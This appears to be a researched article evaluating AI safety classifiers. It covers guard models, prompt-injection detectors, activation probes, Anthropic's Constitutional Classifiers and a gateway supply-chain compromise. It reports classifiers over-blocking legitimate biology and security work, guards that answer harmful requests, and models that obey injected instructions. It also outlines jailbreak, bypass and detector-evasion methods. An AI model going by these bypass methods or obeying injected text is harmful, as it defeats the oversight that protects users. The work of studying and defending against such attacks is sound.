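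Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate, with 85.3% of its verdicts correct. It scored 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 points, and Young suggests that such models may be the better choice where new attacks are likely. But a guard that does poorly on both sets will also show a small drop, and Granite was right on only 56.2% of the public prompts. It also refused about a quarter of the harmless ones.

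Part of the drop comes from the make-up of the two sets. By the paper's totals, 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, against 10 of the 145 new ones. (Its breakdown by source lists 100 prompts too many, but the published accuracies fit these totals.) A guard that lets almost everything through therefore gets many public prompts right without detecting anything. Assuming that each model was equally accurate on harmless prompts in both sets, one can estimate how many harmful prompts it caught in each:

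| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public (estimate) | Harmful caught, new (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

The 26-point drop for Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B almost disappears, and the model missed most harmful prompts in both sets. The drops for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are real and need another explanation.

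Young also found that two guards sometimes answered the harmful request instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did so in 13.6% of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. Young regards this as worse than an ordinary miss. In most deployments the user never sees the guard's text, so the damage depends on how the surrounding software handles a reply that contains no verdict. The software should block the request, and an operator can check that it does before deployment.

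### Contamination or harder prompts

Young suggests that the guards may have been trained on the public prompts, a problem called training-data contamination, but concedes that the study cannot prove it. The new prompts also differ from the public ones, which mostly state a harmful aim openly. Young's put the aim in a plausible professional setting, a style chosen because it was expected to get past guards. Some seem innocent, such as one that asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (manipulating people into giving up access). The annotators agreed closely on the labels, but a guard that follows its own maker's policy could reasonably let that question through.

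Separating the two explanations requires attacks that are alike in form and differ only in whether they were in the guard's training data. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, made this comparison for PIGuard, an injection detector with public training data. That data contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions in the public InjecAgent collection, but only as short prompts. Liu placed all 62 inside the output of software tools. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing the 53 attacks from its training data and 55.8% of those containing the other nine. With only nine new attacks, the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that training on an attack's wording helped.

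Similarity in form between the training and test data mattered much more than exact overlap. PIGuard had trained on 1,116 complete emails, tables and code answers from BIPIA, a benchmark of indirect injections. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 97.9% of BIPIA's attacks, and 95.1% after Liu removed every attack found in its training data. At the same false positive rate, it caught only 2.1% of the injections in AgentDojo, a simulated office, bank and travel agency for testing AI agents. Deleting leaked items from a test may therefore still leave an inflated score.

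*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports a similarly small effect for another guard. Its recall on one attack set fell from 0.806 to 0.784 after its own developers removed a whole contaminated category. Contamination doesn't explain the whole drop, because the removal also took out a type of attack that the guard almost always caught.

Fomin trained classifiers on 18 public datasets and tested them first on held-back examples from the same datasets, then on a dataset left out of training. For classifiers built on Llama-3.1-8B, AUC (the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt) fell from 0.996 to 0.912. Across four models, it fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. Many of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text, so a classifier can do well by recognising a dataset's style. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source dataset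 96.6% of the time.

Contamination in Qwen3Guard is still possible, because Young did not examine its training data. But the evidence above shows that a large drop can occur without memorised test items, and the unusual style of Young's prompts is more likely to be the main cause. Either way, operators can rely on a public score to predict performance only on traffic that resembles the public set.

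### GuardNet on contamination and model size

*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, June 2026) makes a stronger claim of contamination. ProtectAI's detector scored a perfect F1 of 1.000 on 50 prompts that the researchers had generated with a language model and 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, which they take as evidence of memorisation. But the JailbreakBench prompts that a guard should catch are harmful requests, not injections, so an injection detector that had memorised nothing would also miss them. Fomin found that the same detector catches 0% of harmful requests in his collection too.

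The paper also examines model size. GuardNet, built at the Brazilian company Quickium, combines three small neural networks with about 47 million parameters (the adjustable values in a model), while general language models used as guards have several billion. The researchers hypothesize that varied training examples and a well-chosen threshold matter more than size. Their development record supports the claim about examples. Adding new datasets raised an early version's F1 on unseen data from 0.46 to 0.87 with no change of design. When they later had to drop datasets with restrictive licences, F1 fell by about 0.16, and longer training recovered almost none of it.

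GuardNet did worse than two larger models on the JailbreakBench prompts, with an F1 of 0.714 against 0.828 for Mistral-7B and 0.807 for Llama-3.1-8B. Half of the prompts are harmful, so a filter that blocked everything would score 0.667. GuardNet flagged 53% of the harmless prompts, while Llama flagged 8% of them and caught more of the harmful ones. Larger models were not always better at detection, since Qwen2.5-7B, which is similar in size to Mistral and Llama, caught only 28% of the harmful prompts.

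Raising GuardNet's threshold from 0.5 to 0.65 increased its F1 from 0.77 to 0.92, but the test used only 50 prompts, so a few changed verdicts can produce an increase that large. Its clearest advantage is speed, since it takes about 50 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, roughly 400 times faster than the large models on the same hardware.

Young found that the smaller model did better in two families of guards. In Google's ShieldGemma family, the 2-billion-parameter version was right 62.4% of the time and the 9-billion version 54.7%. But the smaller version's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on how Young worded its instructions, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size.

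### Over-blocking, disguised text and shifted data

Shire and Kim published PIDS-Bench in September 2026 to measure aspects of detector performance that a single F1 score doesn't show. It tests seven detectors: three that Shire and Kim trained, two published injection detectors, and two of Meta's guards, Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard. Besides ordinary test prompts, it has separate sets for harmless prompts that resemble attacks, disguised attacks, unfamiliar subjects and unfamiliar formats.

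The set of harmless lookalikes contains 1,472 prompts that discuss security, system prompts or model behaviour without trying to override anything. The researchers took 872 of them from public collections of questions and conversations and wrote the other 600. Their best detector, a fine-tuned version of the small language model DeBERTa, had an F1 of 0.988 on the ordinary test. But it blocked 31.4% of the harmless prompts from public collections and 48.1% of those the researchers wrote.

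Vocabulary seems to be a large part of the cause. A list of suspicious phrases caught only 3.5% of ordinary attacks but flagged 22.9% of the harmless lookalikes. In the simplest trained detector, words such as "system", "instructions" and "guidelines" raised the score. It scored a request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking at 0.850, though this is the kind of question a company's own security staff would ask.

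Raising the threshold did not solve the problem. Shire and Kim found no setting at which their detectors kept an F1 of at least 0.95 while blocking no more than 10% of the lookalikes from public collections. In one training run, DeBERTa scored about a third of all the lookalikes at 0.9 or higher, as high as many real attacks.

They then added 419 harmless security-related prompts to the training data. DeBERTa's false positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the lookalikes they had written, but stayed at about 31% on those from public collections. The researchers had written the new training prompts in much the same style as their test prompts, and the detector learned mostly that style. A vendor that tests its fix only on its own examples could easily think it had solved over-blocking.

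These rates come from a deliberately difficult test set, which has more questions about prompt injection than most companies receive. The trade-off also varies between detectors. ProtectAI's detector blocked only 8.3% of the lookalikes from public collections, but it missed about one in seven ordinary attacks.

The researchers tested 405 attacks disguised by altering characters. Their two fine-tuned detectors caught about 99%, but had trained on the same kinds of disguise, so the result does not show how well they would detect a new kind. Prompt Guard 2 caught 32% and Llama Guard 48%. Both had caught similarly few of the undisguised attacks, so the disguise made little difference to their results.

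On unfamiliar subjects, a detector based on DistilBERT, another small language model, caught only 43.5% of attacks phrased in programming terms, though it blocked few harmless prompts. On legal text it caught nearly all attacks but blocked about a quarter of the harmless passages, with wide variation between training runs. Reformatting had the largest effect. DeBERTa blocked 81% of harmless prompts when the researchers reformatted them, for example by wrapping them as data from another program. Those prompts came from the lookalike set, so part of that figure is the over-blocking already described.

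### Tool outputs and long documents

Format matters especially for AI agents, because a detector in an agent mostly scans the output of software tools, which contains little ordinary prose. Liu collected such outputs by running the correct sequence of tool calls for each task in AgentDojo and in τ-bench, a simulated customer-service system. No attacker was involved, so every output was harmless. PIGuard gave the maximum score of 1.00 to a message confirming a password change. At its default threshold, it flagged 29.5% of the AgentDojo outputs. Because one false alarm can stop a task, that would have blocked 59.8% of the AgentDojo tasks.

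Newer detectors did much better. Horizon-Labs, released in 2026 and trained on the kind of text agents read, flagged none of the AgentDojo outputs at its default threshold. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 82.2% of AgentDojo's injections and all of those in τ-bench. Liu found no attacks from either benchmark in the five agent-related datasets used to train it. It caught only 37.7% on BIPIA, where PIGuard had led. None of the fifteen detectors Liu tested was good at everything. Their false positive rates on AgentDojo predicted those on τ-bench fairly well, so a company can learn something useful by running a detector on its own harmless tool outputs before buying it.

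Long documents add a problem of arithmetic. Many detectors can read only a few hundred words at once, so the software splits a document into overlapping windows and flags the whole document if any window scores above the threshold. If each of N windows has a false positive rate p, and the errors are independent, the rate for the document is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives the example of a 2,000-word document with 402 windows. If errors were independent, an error rate of 1% per window would mean a 98% chance of at least one error in the document. Overlapping windows share most of their text, so their errors aren't independent and the real figure should be lower, though still above 1%.

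Detectors have performed poorly in tests on long documents. *LongPIBench* (2026) tested nine detectors on four tasks, including reviewing papers and screening résumés. Two flagged every harmless document, and two caught no attacks. Prompt Guard 2 missed almost no attacks but flagged between 41% and 95% of the harmless documents, though in Liu's test it had flagged fewer than 1% of short tool outputs.

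### Detectors that read a model's activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that represent what the model has computed so far. An activation-based detector, or probe, calculates a weighted sum of the activations from one layer, using weights learned from labelled examples, and compares the result with a threshold like any other guard classifier. Because the model computes the activations anyway, the check adds very little computation. However, it requires access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a closed model do not have. Fomin suggests that these companies could run a small open model alongside the closed one and probe that instead.

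Probes have done well compared with text-based guards. In Fomin's comparison, one probe caught 66.7% of indirect injections from datasets it had not trained on, about 30 percentage points more than Prompt Guard 2, but its false positive rate was 6.8%, compared with 0.4% for Prompt Guard 2. The results depend heavily on the underlying model. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the InjecAgent attacks when that dataset was held out of training, while one on the small Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

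One reason to read a model's activations is that it may detect an attack and obey it anyway. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested fifteen models on web pages with hidden instructions. In 74% of the cases where a model followed the instructions, the same model identified them as an attack when asked separately. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for the point inside a model that determines whether it obeys. In runs where a model was about to obey an injection, they replaced the activations at one layer with the average from runs where it had refused. This changed little in the early layers, although a probe could already detect the attack there. At the most effective layer, late in the network, the replacement turned 77% to 92% of the runs into refusals.

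Wen and colleagues then trained a detector on that layer of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Tested against harmless questions that used the vocabulary of injections, it reached an AUC of 0.993, compared with 0.709 for a text classifier from ProtectAI. At a 5% false positive rate, it caught every plain injection. An attacker who knew the detector and had full access to the model's internals reduced its recall from 1.00 to 0.48, and the model still obeyed the attacks. Few attackers have such access to a company's model, but anyone can get it for an openly published one.

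The same attacks barely reduced the text classifier's recall, from 0.625 to 0.600. If the two detectors' misses were independent, using both would catch about 79% of these attacks but raise more false alarms. However, the attacker had targeted only one of them, and Wen and colleagues recommend the probe as a complement to other defences. Young, Liu, and Shire and Kim all used fixed sets of attacks, so their reported detection rates would probably also fall against adaptive attackers, like those paid to test Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

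## Constitutional Classifiers: a guardrail tested by bounty and public trial

In January 2025 Anthropic published a design for guard classifiers that stop its Claude models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Outsiders can download the public guards but not these classifiers, so most of the evidence comes from attacks that Anthropic arranged, beginning with a paid bounty and a week-long public trial.

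The guardrail mainly targets universal jailbreaks, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, define as ways of prompting that reliably bypass safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a subject and draw out detailed, specific answers. They reason that an amateur trying to make a weapon would need help with many steps and could not tell right answers from wrong ones, so an occasional detailed answer would not be enough. Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the rate achieved by the best bounty participant. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Real attackers can retry failed steps, so this is an illustration, not an estimate of risk.

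### Written rules and the data made from them

The "constitution" is a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content, written in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry, and the forbidden list includes purifying restricted chemicals. The allowed list is needed to keep the classifier from blocking the whole subject.

A language model without safety training writes questions across all these categories, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Software translates and paraphrases the results and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model generates new attacks. The researchers add harmless questions collected from contractors. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain.

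The original system had two classifiers. One read the user's prompt, and the other read Claude's answer while Claude was writing it. Chat products display an answer as it is written, so a filter that waits for the end is either slow or too late, as Microsoft's was in SearchLeak. Anthropic's output classifier gives a new score after every token. The score pₜ estimates, from the first t tokens alone, the chance that the complete answer will be harmful. The software stops the answer at the first token where

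pₜ > τ

A single high score is enough to end a harmless answer, and the software cannot take back text that the user has already seen. Sharma and colleagues built this into the training. At first the classifier learns from its score at each position. Training then shifts gradually towards the highest score so far,

mₜ = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₜ)

so that a brief spike in a harmless answer counts as a mistake even if the score falls again.

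The software around the classifier also has to work. During the bounty, one report seemed at first to contain a universal jailbreak. The investigation found that a programming error had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer as harmful.

### The first bounty and the automated test

Anthropic ran the bounty over two months through HackerOne, a company that organises such programmes. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 actively participated. They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 a report. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417).

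A language model graded each answer against a checklist drawn from an unguarded model's answers. An answer counted as a success if it earned at least half the unguarded model's score. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report succeeded on more than five. Many of the best reports exploited the grader, for example with very long answers that collected points for loosely related material. The researchers therefore think the scores overstate how useful those answers were.

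The prototype achieved this resistance by refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The bounty showed that a guardrail could withstand skilled attackers, but this one refused too many requests to be commercially viable.

Anthropic then trained smaller classifiers with a longer list of allowed content and tested them on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons. The classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4% and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. They also raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post accompanying the paper, reports that this increase was not statistically significant. The increase was measured only with the chemical-weapons rules, and with rules covering all CBRN weapons, the improved method had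 a false positive rate of about 1.74% on real traffic.

Sharma and colleagues ran a sample of prompts from the bounty against a model with ordinary safety training and no classifiers, and about 14% succeeded. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The output classifier therefore missed about a quarter of the attacks that got past the input classifier.

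### The public trial of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The challenge had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. The same number of people, 339, passed the first level, so the participant count seems to leave out everyone who failed it.

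Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that drew detailed answers to all eight questions. It called another borderline, because the attacker had to supply parts of an answer and adapt the method between questions. The other two passed every level without a general method. On the third day, Anthropic had offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every level and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. It later added prizes for the other two participants, bringing the total to $55,000.

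Anthropic says the trial was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it could normally investigate accounts that kept triggering them and fix the weakness. On the other hand, a determined group could work for much longer than a week and have more to gain than a $20,000 prize. Skilled people broke the system in days, but the trial gives little idea of how long a repaired version would last.

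### Reading the question and answer together

Later tests found a structural weakness. The output classifier checked the answer without the question, so an attacker could write a question that gave a harmless-looking answer its real meaning. This resembles a parser differential, because the model had context that the filter lacked. Disguising text also tends to make the model less capable. Two other attacks, whose disguised answers did not depend on the question for their meaning, cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The difference between the two suggests that attackers could find other attacks that reduce accuracy less.

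*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair of classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt and the answer together as the model writes. This made attacks harder to find but took 50% more compute to run than the older design, so Anthropic needed a way to use it less often.

### What a two-stage cascade saves

In a cascade, a cheap classifier screens everything and passes only doubtful cases to an expensive one. The idea is older than language models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces it to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, which used a cheap first layer to discard most of the candidates. If the first check costs c₁, the second costs c₂, and a share e of exchanges goes on to the second, the average cost per exchange is

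C = c₁ + e × c₂

In Anthropic's first cascade, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the stronger second one and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the first uses 1 unit of compute per exchange and the second uses 3, running the second on all of 1,000 exchanges takes 3,000 units. The cascade uses 1,000 units for the first stage and 300 for the 100 escalated exchanges. The total is 1,300 units, about 57% less.

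The first stage accounts for 77% of the compute, so making the second stage more efficient would save little. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the first stage with a probe on the model's own activations, which adds almost no compute. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. In the example, 55 exchanges at 3 units each use 165 units, about an eighth of the first cascade's total and in line with the saving the researchers report.

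A cascade also allows the first stage to raise more false alarms, because a flag only sends the exchange to the second stage. In the final system, about one in 110 escalated exchanges ended in a refusal. But the second stage never checks an attack that the first one misses. If the first stage flags 98% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 93%. Designers therefore set a low threshold for escalation.

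To keep one odd word from triggering the probe, the researchers trained it on scores averaged over 16 tokens. For escalated exchanges, the system combines the two raw scores:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

Using the probe and an external classifier together works better than using either alone. On past jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less with an external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other. This is direct evidence that layers that examine different things share fewer mistakes. Anthropic also argues that a model's internal states are much harder to manipulate than its output. The attacker who fooled Wen and colleagues' probe had full access to the model's internal states, but Anthropic keeps those of its own models private.

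### How much better is the new system?

Cunningham and colleagues record a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single attack gets answers to more than five of eight questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
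| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| First cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and well supported. Anthropic reports that the final system adds about 1% to computation when it guards Claude Opus 4.

The claim about refusals is weaker. Anthropic reports that they fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% is a statistically insignificant rise measured in 5,000 conversations in 2025. The final system's refusal rate is only about a third lower than that of the older design in the table, and the first cascade refused fewer requests than the final system. Still, 0.05% is low. It was measured over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and includes any real attacks that the system stopped, so the rate for harmless requests may be even lower.

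The evidence on security rests on very few successful attacks. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about four high-risk vulnerabilities, but chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The guarded models also differed between tests, and the bounty's terms and questions changed between rounds. The improvement is probably real, since the redesign removed a known weakness, but these counts cannot establish its size.

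Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and Anthropic reports that nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that got the system to answer all eight questions in enough detail. Elsewhere in their paper, Cunningham and colleagues describe universal jailbreaks as strategies that consistently work on "a majority of target queries". The one high-risk vulnerability worked on at least six of the eight questions, so it would arguably qualify under that definition.

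A bounty can also miss jailbreaks that more determined attackers find. The conference abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that, after more than 560,000 queries, no attack on the first cascade got fully detailed answers to all eight questions. But in a footnote to the full paper, Cunningham and colleagues disclose that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks of that system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

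### One model with two sets of safeguards

In 2026 Anthropic began to rely on classifiers to decide who could use its strongest models, and for what. It had limited Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations in April because of the model's skill at cyberattacks. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported the release of a public version, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. Fable 5 has the full safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some of them lifted for approved customers.

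A security team checking its own software and a criminal preparing to attack it may send identical requests, which no classifier can tell apart from the text alone, however well trained. Under this arrangement, Anthropic can instead check who the customer is. The protection then depends on that check and on the security of the customer's account, since anyone who takes over an approved account also gets the looser safeguards. Anthropic keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

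Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). A flagged request went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and the user was told. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and obtained a list of software vulnerabilities, along with code that exploited one of them. The order barred access by foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic retrained the classifier, which then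 blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but interrupted routine coding and debugging more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic called the bypass minor because it had reached only the "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks as a precaution. A wide margin gives protection because an attack that gets slightly past the boundary still obtains nothing dangerous. But it also blocks harmless requests, which false-positive figures can leave out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", so a harmless request blocked on purpose inside the margin doesn't count as one, even if the user who sent it would consider it one.

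Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, keep the same arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the only difference between them is that Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations in those fields can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

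Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing (authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses), exploit writing and most biology research. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked cybersecurity requests, and Opus 5 answers the blocked biology requests. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 overall, about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and about 40% fewer in biology. If nearly all the blocked requests were in those two subjects, these figures imply that roughly three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity.

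### Coverage and blocked research

One could object that the 2025 classifiers guarded against very little, since a system trained on rules about chemical weapons does nothing against fraud or prompt injection. Anthropic could defend the narrow focus, because narrow rules are easier to learn and CBRN weapons could cause the worst harm. The method can also cover a new subject once someone writes rules for it.

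Wider coverage can also block legitimate use, as Fable 5 showed. Anthropic launched it with almost all biology questions blocked, because it judged that the model could give serious help to someone developing a biological weapon. Legitimate work can look much the same. Making a live vaccine, for instance, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) describes how the company rewrote the constitution to cover harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. Biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85% in its tests, and people could ask about symptoms or lab results with far fewer interruptions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic acknowledged that this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

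Security workers had a similar complaint. Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO in June that Fable 5 had rerouted his routine work on incident response and detection. Fable 5.1 later relaxed one restriction by letting all users search source code for vulnerabilities.

Sending a flagged request to a weaker model is better for the user than refusing it, but it still has drawbacks. In the blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) notes a 5.1-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The two models have identical weights, and Anthropic attributes the gap to cyber safeguards, although by paddo's account the tasks had nothing to do with cyberattacks. Paddo also reads the system card as showing that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests ran on the fallback model. If that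 is right, a false alarm can send a harmless user's request to a model that is easier to attack.

Whether these drawbacks are acceptable depends on the harm prevented. Delaying a vaccine researcher is a loss, but a verification programme can reduce it, while nobody can undo a biological attack. This argument is strongest for the few requests that would help build a weapon, and much weaker for ordinary debugging, where a wrongly blocked user gains nothing from the extra caution and the weaker model may be able to do the same task.

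### Tests run by the developer

Anthropic designed the classifiers, wrote the test questions, built the grader and decided which jailbreaks counted as universal. It also ran most of the Fable 5.1 evaluations. A company in that position can choose favourable measures without falsifying anything, and the 87% fall in refusals is one such measure.

Anthropic has also published results that weaken its case, including the prototype's 44% refusal rate and the successful jailbreak in the public trial. It paid outsiders to find failures and has given government testers access. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards on Fable 5 before and after the June repair, and Anthropic reports that the center's researchers found both versions "extraordinarily strong". An external bounty of more than 1,000 hours had produced no universal jailbreak of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, but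 Anthropic disclosed at the launch that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first test. In the Fable 5 system card, the company concludes that breaking these safeguards is extremely difficult "though not impossible".

Anthropic claims that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as before despite the 55% fall in blocks. A better classifier can block less without becoming less robust, and the August biology update shows how clearer rules might help. But a looser threshold would also reduce blocks, and customers would notice only that fewer requests were blocked. To determine whether the classifier improved or the threshold was loosened, an outside tester would need to attack Fable 5.1 and 5.2 with the same effort and publish the successful attacks alongside the false alarms.

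## Gateways and rule-based filters: the LiteLLM compromise and a survey of command filters

Anthropic runs its classifiers on its own servers, but a company that rents models from several providers often puts its checks in a model gateway, which it may run itself. Shriki's *Off Guard* (2026) describes LiteLLM as the most popular open-source gateway. In 2026 attackers twice planted credential-stealing code in LiteLLM, without using a prompt either time.

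### What a gateway does and what it holds

An application sends its request to the gateway with a key that the gateway issued. The gateway checks the key, applies any budget or rate limit, and chooses a model. It converts the request into the model provider's format, attaches the company's key for that provider, and forwards it. When the answer comes back, the gateway can filter it, log it and charge the cost to the right team. Developers can switch models without rewriting their applications, and an administrator can cut off one application without replacing the provider key they all share.

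The provider keys are therefore stored in one place. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, describes them as the most valuable keys in a company's AI systems. The gateway also has to decrypt the traffic to filter it. The application's encrypted connection ends at the gateway, which opens a second one to the provider, so system prompts, retrieved documents and answers are in plain text between the two.

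### Design choices for a gateway filter

A gateway filter checks only traffic that goes through the gateway. Employees bypass it when they use personal chatbot accounts, and developers bypass it when they put a provider key in their own programs. Assistants built into purchased software usually bypass it too, because the vendor's servers call the model. A company can close some of these routes by keeping provider keys only in the gateway and blocking other connections to the providers, but an intruder in the gateway then gets every key.

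The operator also has to decide what happens when the filter crashes or takes too long. A filter that fails open lets requests through unchecked, while one that fails closed refuses them. If the filter is unavailable 0.1% of the time and the company sends 100,000 requests a day, about 100 requests a day will be refused or go unchecked, depending on that choice. Failing open carries little risk if attacks are rare and failures happen by chance, but an attacker who can overload the filter can cause a failure deliberately. A company might reasonably fail open for drafting emails and closed for anything that moves money.

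Checks also add delay. If a check takes 0.2 seconds and the model takes 0.8 seconds to start answering, running them one after the other takes 1 second. Running both at once takes 0.8 seconds, but the company pays for answers it then throws away, and the application must not act on any of the model's output until the check has finished.

Streamed answers raise the same problem as in SearchLeak, where Microsoft's output filter acted too late. A gateway can hold back part of the answer and check it before passing it on. If the model writes 50 tokens a second, holding back 100 tokens delays the text by two seconds. Anthropic's classifiers avoid most of this delay by scoring each token as the model writes it, and a gateway with a fast enough classifier could do the same.

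The model's request to use a tool is part of its answer, so it passes through the gateway, but the application normally runs the tool. The filter can block a forbidden payment if it waits for the whole request, since the amount and the recipient may arrive in separate pieces. It can't check what the tool then did unless the company also routes tool traffic through the gateway. The tool's output passes through the gateway on its way to the model, so the filter can check it for injected instructions.

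No independent test of a complete commercial model firewall appears to be public. Young, Fomin and Liu tested classifiers that anyone can download. Some commercial products may contain similar classifiers, but those tests do not show how a product behaves when its filter fails or whether it checks tool calls. A buyer can find out both in a trial, by switching the filter off and by sending its own harmless traffic through the product.

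### The March 2026 compromise

LiteLLM is available as a standalone gateway or as a library that developers build into their own programs. Developers usually install it from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public repository of Python software.

The attack began with Trivy, a program that scans software for known security flaws. On 19 March 2026, attackers used compromised credentials to publish a malicious version of it, according to Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026). LiteLLM ran Trivy when building its software and had not pinned it to one known version. According to the company's account in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), all the build steps shared one environment, which also held long-lived credentials for publishing releases. Dholakia and Jaff believe that the malicious scanner read those credentials and passed them to the attackers.

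The attackers uploaded LiteLLM version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, bypassing the normal release process. They uploaded version 1.82.8 at 10:52. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware looked for environment variables (settings that often contain passwords), keys for logging in to servers, cloud credentials, database passwords, and tokens for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines. The malware encrypted what it found and sent it to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own.

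In version 1.82.7, the malware ran only if a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway component. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python executes every time it starts, so the malware ran even if no program used LiteLLM.

That file also led to the attack's discovery, because the malware started a new copy of Python, which triggered the file again in an endless loop. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) calls this a bug in the malware. At 10:58 a plugin in a FutureSearch engineer's code editor installed version 1.82.8 as a dependency, and about 11,000 processes soon froze his laptop. He investigated with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which at first attributed the problem to a runaway process of its own. By 11:40 they had found the malicious file. Without the bug, the malware might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

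### How long the bad versions were available

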